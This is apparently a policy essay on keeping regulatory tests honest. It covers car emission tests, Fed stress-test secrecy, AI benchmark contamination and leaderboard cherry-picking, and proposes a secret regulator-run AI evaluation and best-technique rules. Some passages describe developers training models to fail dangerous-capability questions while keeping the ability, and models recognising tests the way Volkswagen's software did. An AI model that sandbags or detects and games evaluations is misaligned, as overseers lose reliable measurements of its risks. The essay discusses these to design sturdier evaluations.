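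Most of the growth in the gap came from optimising cars for the test and exploiting loopholes in it. For example, the rollers have to imitate air and tyre resistance, and manufacturers supplied their own resistance figures, which were lower than those independent organisations measured. These figures accounted for more than a third of the gap by one estimate, and other tolerances in the laboratory procedure accounted for more than half by another. Technicians also left the air conditioning off. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were fitting each new design to the test. A manufacturer that reported realistic figures had to spend more than its rivals to meet the same limit.

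Volkswagen went further and broke the law. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test from signs such as speed, running time and the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A secret sequence of speeds would have made the test harder to recognise, but the software could still have detected that nobody was steering.

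### The new cycle and the road test

The EU began replacing the old cycle in September 2017, five years after the ICCT first reported the growing gap. For CO₂, it adopted the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is more realistic but is still a published laboratory cycle. For nitrogen oxides, it added a test on public roads, which became compulsory for most new cars in September 2019. Traffic, weather and route vary between drives, so a manufacturer cannot know the exact sequence of driving conditions in advance.

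*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) gives the newest CO₂ figures. These come mainly from fuel meters, which the EU has required in new cars since 2021, and partly from records that German drivers enter on a website.

| Cars from | Official test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old cycle | 15 sources, eight countries | 8% |
| 2017 | Old cycle | 15 sources, eight countries | 39% |
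| 2018 | Old cycle | German drivers | 30% |
| 2018 | WLTP | German drivers | 8% |
| 2021 | WLTP | On-board meters | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | On-board meters | 19% |
| 2021, plug-in hybrids | WLTP | On-board meters | 265% |
| 2023, plug-in hybrids | WLTP | On-board meters | 401% |

Only rows with the same road data are comparable. The German drivers mostly own their cars, while the meters also cover company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel. The two rows for 2018 best show what the new cycle achieved. The gap has since begun to widen again: among cars with an engine, average official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by about 1%. Carmakers seem to optimise for a realistic test too when they know it in advance, although the gap has so far grown more slowly than it did under the old test.

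Plug-in hybrids have a different problem. They can run on a battery or on fuel, and the official figure depends on an assumed share of driving on the battery, u:

official figure = u × emissions on the battery + (1 − u) × emissions once it is empty

A hypothetical plug-in hybrid emits no CO2 on its battery and 150 grams per kilometre on its engine. If regulators assume that owners drive 80% of their distance on the battery, the official figure is 30 grams per kilometre. If owners rarely plug the car in and the true share is 30%, it emits 105 grams, which is 250% more than the official figure. Keeping the laboratory test secret would not have corrected this error, because it comes from an assumption about owners' behaviour.

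The EU adjusted the formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026). Scheduling a correction in advance evidently doesn't protect it from people who would lose money because of it.

Regulators now also check cars after sale. According to the European Commission, national authorities must test cars already in use to verify their official CO₂ values, and the Commission must compare those values with the meters' readings. Díaz and colleagues want a manufacturer's future limits to tighten automatically if the gap between the two grows. That would remove most of the reward for optimising a car to the laboratory test.

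### The price of secrecy in bank stress tests

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began testing whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Each year it invents a recession, with falling house prices and rising unemployment, and uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses. The result determines the bank's stress capital buffer, which is capital it has to hold on top of the legal minimum. If a bank's capital would fall from 12% to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is about 4 percentage points plus an allowance for dividends.

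Banks saw the recession scenario but not the full models. A bank that knew the models could buy assets whose risk the models underestimated, and if several banks bought the same assets, they could all fail together. But because of the secrecy, banks could not check the models for mistakes, and their requirements changed unpredictably from year to year. The models also worked much like regulations, but without the public comment that American agencies normally have to invite. In December 2024, industry groups representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and others sued.

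In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its stress-test models and scenarios every year, and to take comments on the scenarios and any important model changes before using them. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, regretted that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. An official quoted by GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers, argued that examiners could deal with gaming of the tests by watching for changes in what banks hold.

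The first round of comments on stress test scenarios drew five responses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios very similar to those it had proposed. It also froze the banks' capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public feedback. Michael Barr, a member of the board, dissented (Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). He had opposed public comment on the models because he thought it would "cause the tests to stagnate", and he regarded the freeze as the first example of this. In the test results that June, the banks' capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, and the results changed no bank's buffer (Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

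The board adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the vote against. From 2028 the board will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve yearly swings in the requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the stress tests are an increasingly hollow exercise, and that the board should stop using them to set capital requirements and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses.

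Barr's worry is well founded, although one frozen year during a transition is weak evidence for it. Every important model change will now wait for a round of comments, and with averaging, half of each buffer will depend on the previous year's test. The banks' complaint was also fair, because an error in a secret model could cost a bank billions of dollars and nobody outside the Federal Reserve could have found it.

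An AI regulator has an easier choice than the Federal Reserve. The Fed relies on a few scenarios and one set of models, so publishing them reveals most of the test. An AI test can contain thousands of questions. The regulator can publish the topics, the scoring rules and last year's questions, take comments on all of them, and still keep next year's questions secret.

### Contamination and repeated testing

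Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and public benchmarks usually end up in some of these collections. A model may then answer a question correctly because the answer was in its training data. Developers can search for exact copies and delete them, but translations, paraphrases and forum discussions of the answers are harder to find.

Running a secret test can also reveal it. Most leading models run on the developer's own servers, so an evaluator who sends a secret question hands it to the company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much training on such questions can improve a model's results. It studied Chatbot Arena, a popular website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Companies that serve their own models on the site receive every question put to those models. When the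 researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

A developer can inflate a score without seeing a single question, simply by testing many versions and reporting the best. Let p be the true pass rate of each version and n the number of items. The expected best score is about

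p + m × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where m is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 equally good models with a true pass rate of 50% and a test of 1,000 items, m is 2.51, and

2.51 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.04

The winner is therefore expected to score about 54%, 4 points too high. With 10 versions, the error would be about 2.4 points. The formula assumes the versions make unrelated mistakes, but versions of one model tend to fail on the same items. If their results had a correlation of 0.75, the error for 100 versions would halve to about 2 points.

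A few points matter a great deal when there is a pass mark. If the mark were 53%, one of these models would have about a 3% chance of passing by luck. A developer allowed 100 independent attempts would pass at least once about 95% of the time.

In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score, and could instead report the lowest of the 100 results, which would be about 4 points too low. A developer who had seen the questions could also train the model to fail or refuse those questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

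### Ways to protect a test from its own scores

Exact scores reveal information about the answers even when the questions stay secret. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a cheat could submit 100 sheets of random answers, reverse every sheet that scored below half, and then take the majority answer to each question. The resulting sheet would get about 60% right, even though the cheat had not read any of the questions.

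In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder. The organiser announces a new score only if a submission beats the best one so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. With a margin of 3 points, nearly all the cheat's random sheets would receive the same reply, and the cheat would learn almost nothing. The guarantee that Blum and Hardt proved allows for an error in the leaderboard that grows, apart from a constant factor, as

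(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n items. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so extra attempts do little damage. But for 100 submissions and 1,000 items the expression comes to about 0.23, or 23 points. This is a worst case, and real errors should be far smaller, but a regulator who relied on the guarantee alone would need a much larger test.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a related method, the reusable holdout, in the same year. Developers have a practice set, while the organiser keeps another set secret. When a developer asks how well a model does, the organiser compares the model's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the developer receives only the practice score, which reveals very little about the secret items. If they are far apart, the developer receives the secret score with random noise added, and the organiser counts this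 answer towards a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the organiser needs new secret items. A regulator could use retired questions as the practice set.

### How much overfitting researchers have found

Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) found less damage from repeated testing than many people had feared. Researchers had been reusing the same public test images for years, so Recht's team collected new ones for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test, those gains should have disappeared on the new images. The team concluded that accuracy probably fell because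 the new images were a little harder.

This is good evidence about image classifiers from the 2010s, which learned from a fixed set of training images. Today's language models learn from much of the web, which may include the test. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, wrote more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set and kept them private. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little difference. Contamination therefore varies a lot between developers, so a regulator cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score.

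Chatbot Arena's organisers let a few companies test models repeatedly in private and publish only the results they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. To see how much a second attempt could raise a score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

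The experiment used only two pairs, and several of the authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for its simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Still, the identical copies show that luck alone can move a model several places. Visitors to the Arena ask new questions every day, but this did not prevent developers from selecting their best scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and capping the number of private versions, for example at three.

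Hiding the questions also gives power to whoever holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about private companies that write secret tests and also do business with the developers they rank. Models trained on data from such a company may have an advantage, because the same specialists' preferences influence both the training data and the marking. Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that outsiders took to be secret. Its organiser, Epoch AI, later acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them.

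### A secret test run by regulators

Public institutes could run a secret test that avoids most of these problems. Their staff would write the items with outside specialists, such as virologists and security researchers. No outsider would see more than a few dozen items, and nobody who sells training data to developers could take part. A second specialist would check each answer.

The institutes might keep a pool of 6,000 short items and draw 1,000 for each test, in fixed proportions by topic and difficulty. Each year they would retire 2,000, publish the harmless ones with their answers, and add 2,000 new ones. Publication would give developers and critics something to inspect, which the banks lacked.

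The model should run on computers the developer cannot monitor, much as NIST runs face recognition software on its own machines. If a developer refuses to let a model leave its servers, the institutes should assume that the developer has recorded every question and never reuse those questions for that company. In that case, 2,000 new questions a year would cover two full tests per developer. Monthly updates would get a spot check of about 100 questions.

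To detect leaks, evaluators could compare a model's scores on old and new items of similar difficulty. With 500 of each and a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.06

so a leak that raised the score on old items by 15 points would be obvious, but one worth 3 points would go unnoticed.

Each release would get one official attempt and, after repairs, a second with different test items. The institutes would keep every result, including failures, and would check that the version on sale is the one they tested. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee on Chatbot Arena that the tested and released versions match.

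Developers need to know enough about a failure to repair it, but the institutes can't reuse any question a developer has seen. Developers could receive rounded scores by topic, a description of each kind of failure and about 20 sample items, which the institutes would then retire. If a developer disputed the result, a small panel of independent experts with security clearance would examine the full record. Appeals matter because unexplained decisions make people suspicious. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards. Sexton (2026) complains in *Check Before Launch* that the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

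Countries can share such a test without sharing the items. They would agree on topics, difficulty and scoring software, and each would write and store its own part of the bank. When a developer submitted a model, each country would run its part and send the others only the scores. Suppose that ten countries take part, and each has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

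1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If each country held a tenth of the question bank, a single leak would expose 600 items instead of possibly the whole bank. A country with few specialists might write weaker questions, so the others would need to review a sample of them. The agreement would describe only this procedure, and an institute could replace a bad item without asking any other government.

The United States could afford the cost, but it would be large compared with what the country now spends. CAISI, the US testing centre, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million a year. The prices below are assumptions.

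| Expense | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| New short items | 2,000 at $1,000 each | $2 million |
| New tasks for agents | 150 at $20,000 each | $3 million |
| Staff | 20 people at $250,000 each | $5 million |
| Computing and secure rooms | | $2 million |
| Total | | $12 million |

This would use 80% of CAISI's current budget and leave little for research into better methods. If ten countries shared the writing equally, the American share of the cost in the first two rows would fall from $5 million to $500,000, and the total would fall to $7.5 million, half the current budget. If CAISI had a budget of $100 million, the whole scheme would use 12% of it.

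### Limits of secrecy

A secret test can still measure the wrong thing. If refusing harmful requests is a poor proxy for safety, a test that uses a hidden list of harmful requests will also be poor. A secret laboratory cycle would likewise have been a poor test for plug-in hybrids.

Secrecy can preserve such a fault, because outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they never see. In 2024 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU, one of the most widely used public benchmarks, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. They could do this only because the questions were public. Under the scheme above, outsiders would not see a faulty item until the institutes retired it, up to three years after writing it. Dangerous items might never become public, so independent reviewers with clearance would have to check them while they were in use.

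A model may also recognise a test it has never seen from its format or an implausible scenario, much as Volkswagen's software detected a test when the steering wheel stayed still. New questions in the same style will not prevent this. Regulators could send some questions through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with normal requests, so that neither the model nor the developer had an obvious sign of a test. This would work for short questions about fraud or medical advice. It would be much harder to test an agent's conduct over several days this way, and reckless to test an attack on real systems.

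## Best-available-technique rules for industrial pollution

New questions cannot fix a poor method, so somebody also has to replace methods as the science improves. Some laws try to ensure this by requiring the best current method without naming it. German law has many such clauses, and the European Union applies a more elaborate version to about 52,000 power plants, steelworks, pig farms and other large installations. The European records show how quickly the requirements under such a law change in practice.

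### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. An appeal court believed that parliament should have set more concrete criteria, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The court compared three formulas that let a statute refer to technical knowledge without specifying it.

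Suppose a new sensor detects leaks in a chemical plant twice as fast as the usual one. If the law requires "generally recognised technical rules", the operator can keep the old sensor until most practising engineers prefer the new one. If the law requires the "state of the art", the operator must switch once the new one is on the market and works, even if few plants have it. The Atomic Energy Act uses the strictest formula, the "state of science and technology". Under it, if researchers have shown that even the new sensor would miss a dangerous leak, the operator cannot get a licence without a better safeguard, even if none exists yet.

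| Formula | What regulators and courts must establish | Who has most to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules | What most practitioners think | Anyone who calls an official standard outdated |
| State of the art | Which available method works best, even if experts disagree | The authority, which has to settle the experts' dispute |
| State of science and technology | What the latest research shows about the danger | The applicant, who gets no licence without the necessary precautions |

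The first row favours old methods because German courts presume that technical standards reflect the recognised rules, as Schmitz explains in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*. Rebutting this presumption requires evidence that most practitioners have adopted newer methods.

The judges accepted that the stricter formulas make the law less certain, but they thought rigid rules would be worse, a "regression at the expense of safety", because parliament cannot keep up with reactor engineering. They also held that the acceptable probability of an accident must fall as its possible consequences become more serious. A 1985 ruling, cited in a court brief published by the anti-nuclear doctors' group IPPNW, left evaluating scientific disputes to the licensing authorities rather than judges.

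Open wording gives officials a lot of power. The builders of the Kalkar reactor finished it in 1985 but never obtained an operating permit, because the party governing the state had turned against nuclear power. They gave up in March 1991, according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*. The open wording was not the main reason, but a company is more exposed to a change of government when its duties depend on officials' judgement rather than on a list.

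### From Seville to a factory's permit

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, adopted in 2010, requires permits to reflect the "best available techniques". A technique is "best" if it protects the environment most effectively, and "available" if it is developed enough for the industry to use at an affordable cost.

A European Commission bureau in Seville coordinates decisions on which techniques qualify. For each industry, it brings together a group of officials, company experts and environmental campaigners, who choose the most important pollutants and collect data from existing plants. For water pollution from chemical works, for example, the bureau plotted how much solid material each plant released and which treatment it used. The group uses such data to identify the best techniques and the range of emissions that plants achieve with them. The bureau publishes all this in a reference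 document.

The document's central chapter, the "conclusions", then goes to a forum representing the same interests for an opinion and to a committee of member states for a vote. If the committee approves the conclusions, the Commission adopts them as law. National authorities have four years to update permits and make sure plants comply.

Suppose the range for a pollutant is 50 to 100 milligrams per cubic metre of gas. A plant that emits 140 must invest, while a plant at 90 can carry on. A plant that reaches 20 with a new technique gets no immediate benefit under its permit, but its data may lead to a lower range at the next review. Companies can choose any technique that keeps them within the limit. An authority may allow more than 100 only if local or technical conditions would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit, and it must set a lower limit where an air or water quality standard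 requires one.

### Large combustion plants

The first reference document for large power and heating plants dates from July 2006, according to *Best Available Techniques and BREF documents*. The document was not binding because the directive then in force let authorities depart from it, which they often did. By June 2015 the experts had worked through a revision. TFTEI (2015), a United Nations task force on pollution control techniques, noted about 50 formal disagreements and many issues that nobody had discussed.

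The member states voted on 28 April 2017. Approval required at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Twenty of the 28 voted in favour, representing 65.14% of the population. The Commission published the binding conclusions on 17 August 2017, giving existing plants until 17 August 2021 to comply.

| Count from | To the binding conclusions, August 2017 | To the deadline for existing plants, August 2021 |
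|---|---|---|
| First reference document, July 2006 | 11 years 1 month | 15 years 1 month |
| Experts' revision, June 2015 | 2 years 2 months | 6 years 2 months |

The second row is the better measure of the revision lag but probably still understates it, because the experts could only choose techniques that some plants were already using. Part of the delay was reasonable, since a power company may need time to design, buy and install a large filter.

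Poland nearly undid the result. On 30 March 2017, a day before the right to do so expired, it asked for a vote under an older majority rule. The Commission refused because the vote would take place after the expiry date. In January 2021, the General Court ruled in *Poland v Commission* that Poland only had to make the request before that date, and that the proposal would have failed under the older rule. The court annulled the conclusions less than seven months before the deadline. Poland had also complained that several limits rested on incorrect and unrepresentative data, but the court did not examine this because the voting error was sufficient for annulment.

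To avoid a gap in protection, the court kept the annulled limits in force for up to twelve months. EEB's *EU air pollution rules for Large Combustion Plants remain valid* pointed out at the time that the deadline for plants had not moved. After a new vote, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326* (2021) restored the conclusions unchanged.

Slow reviews are common even without a lawsuit. LAI (2011), a body of German federal and state pollution officials, found that revisions of nine reference documents had each taken about five years or more. Slides by the French environment ministry, the Ministère de la transition écologique et solidaire (2017), show that one step planned for four to six months had recently taken 13 or 14. Eleven documents on the European Commission's current list, *BAT reference documents*, date from 2009 or earlier, including one on industrial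 cooling systems from December 2001, though work on replacing some of them has begun. The duty to use the best techniques has stayed in force all that time, while the official description of those techniques has aged.

### Effects on emissions and innovation

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020) estimated that air pollution from these installations caused just under €100 billion of damage in 2017, less than half the figure about a decade earlier. Most of the reduction came from large combustion plants, and the analysis identified fixed emission limits as the main cause. Those limits came from an older directive and took effect in 2008. The 2017 conclusions did not yet bind existing plants. The best-documented improvement is therefore evidence for a fixed requirement rather than for best-technique rules, at least where officials can measure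 the harm directly and the limit is strict enough.

Evidence about the conclusions themselves is mixed. A review of those for iron and steel found that they had affected only about 20% of the industry's processes, though this figure is uncertain, partly because most of the industry declined to cooperate. Experts had done much of the work on these conclusions before the stricter directive existed. A forecast suggested that the 2017 conclusions would reduce emissions at about 72% of the largest plants burning coal and other solid fuels. ClientEarth's *EU's General Court slaps down industry attempt to fight new pollution laws* cites an estimate that cleaner combustion plants would save at least €20.5 billion a year in health costs, but this is also a forecast, and ClientEarth campaigns for stricter limits. The Commission has no EU-wide data on whether plants comply with their permits and assumes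 that they do.

The rules have spread existing techniques more clearly than they have encouraged new ones. The conclusions enlarged the market for good equipment, and some techniques that one document described as "emerging" became best available techniques in the next. Still, the Commission judged that the directive's contribution to innovation was limited and that best available techniques were "inherently 'backward looking'". Few companies used a provision that exempted them from the limits for up to nine months while they tested new techniques.

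### Who supplies the evidence

Regulators depend on companies for most of the data. Companies know what their equipment costs but often treat the figures as confidential. In the Commission's survey, half of the industry respondents complained that reviews rarely or never took enough account of costs, although industry had generally supplied little cost data. Some participants said that companies could dominate the expert groups. The experts also have difficulty setting limits for pollutants that few plants measure. AI regulators would have the same difficulty with risks that few evaluators test for, such as a model's ability to evade oversight.

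Permits also tend to set limits at the weak end of the range, which makes that end the requirement in practice. In the Commission's sample, only about 15% of limits were stricter than the law's minimum. Some countries had written the choice of the weak end into national guidance. The weak end was usually stricter than the plant's previous limit, so it still forced some improvement.

The word "available" has a similar effect. If no company has paid to develop a cleaner process, that process will not appear in the data, and the law cannot require it. The Commission replies that a company or supplier with a better technique can expect a larger market after the next review. This is an incentive, but a weak one if the next review may be ten years away.

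The EU tried to correct some of this when it revised the directive in 2024. Authorities must now set the strictest limits that a plant can achieve with the best available techniques, instead of adopting the weak end of the range. Companies can test an emerging technique for up to 24 months, and those that commit to one with better results can have six years to reach its emission levels instead of the usual four. A new innovation centre assesses how mature emerging techniques are. EEB (2024), a federation of environmental groups, argued that the method for choosing best techniques also had to change if industry was to transform. Member states had until July 2026 to put the revision into national law, so it is too early to see an effect.

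Under the US Clean Air Act, a company that wants to build or greatly expand a major source of pollution in an area with acceptable air must use the "best available control technology". The permitting agency decides what that means for each plant. Agencies usually ask the applicant to list every available control, rank them by effectiveness and justify any choice other than the most effective. A technique that one plant adopts this year can therefore raise the requirement for the next applicant without any vote. But an old plant can avoid this process for decades if its owner never makes a major change. Results also depend on the skill of each agency.

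### Applying the duty to AI evaluations

The American approach would suit AI developers better than it suits power plants, because developers release new models every few months and each release would count as a new application. For each serious risk, a developer could list the known evaluation methods, rank them and, if it did not use the strongest, explain why. An inspector would find it easier to check that explanation than to prove from scratch that a better method exists. These steps would also add some procedure to the state-of-the-art duty in the EU's Code of Practice.

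An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions without knowing which filter the plant uses. AI regulators have no such independent measure of danger, because the evaluation is itself the measurement. They could, however, rank evaluation methods by how many planted flaws each one finds. If one audit method finds 30 of 40 and another finds 20, a developer could use the first method or any other that finds at least 30 of 40 in a fresh set. Regulators could also check methods against known incidents, and a second team should repeat the result.

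Someone has to publish the ranking. A small precedent comes from German computer security, where the industry association TeleTrusT publishes *State of the art*, a guide that rates security measures by a published method. TeleTrusT invites public discussion of each update, and Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide 'State of the Art in IT Security'* (2025) describes the 2025 edition as a complete revision. But Schmitz warns that industry associations want approval for what they already consider best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. For AI, government institutes, academics and independent evaluators could vote on the ranking, while developers supplied evidence and published any objections. Firms that sell evaluations should not vote on their own methods.

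The timetable matters as much as the membership. If a better method can appear at any moment between two reviews, the average wait before it becomes compulsory is

T/2 + r + c

where T is the time between reviews, r is the time from the close of evidence to the decision, and c is the time allowed for compliance. With a review every ten years, three years to decide and four to comply, the wait is 12 years. An AI panel that met every six months, decided in two and allowed three for compliance would bring it down to eight months. Developers do not have to build anything like a filter, so three months should usually be enough. Eight months would still have been too slow for ARC-AGI-3, which went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in six. The panel should therefore rank methods and let the testing institutes change the tasks whenever they need to.

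If developers must follow the latest edition of the testing guidance, regulators could keep the duty fair by judging each test against the edition in force when the test began. They would also need to cover models already on the market. EU data protection law requires companies to consider the state of the art both when they design a system and while they use it. An AI rule could similarly require developers to retest any model still on sale within three months of a new edition.

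| | Fixed test list | Open clause | Open clause with scheduled expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Run the named tests | Use the state of the art and justify the choice | Match or beat the methods in the current edition |
| Who decides that a method is outdated | Whoever can amend the rule | The regulator, one developer at a time | An expert panel, on fixed dates |
| When a better method becomes compulsory | After an amendment, perhaps years later | At once in theory, often after a dispute in practice | After about eight months in the example |
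| Main danger | The old test stays in force | Officials accept common practice, or make demands nobody could predict | The current edition becomes a fixed list |

A fixed list costs the least to enforce and works well for mature methods, such as those for detecting child sexual abuse material. For dangerous capabilities and hidden goals, the scheduled review looks best, because developers know what to expect for the next few months but can't count on the same test for years. Requirements could change faster under an open clause alone, but only if the regulator is confident enough to reject what every leading company does.

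Negotiators would have to decide in advance what happens when a review is late. In the Polish case, the judges had to improvise a twelve-month extension. An agreement on AI could let each edition of the approved list expire after nine months but keep the underlying duty in force. Developers would then have to justify their methods individually, which would give them a reason to want the next edition on time.
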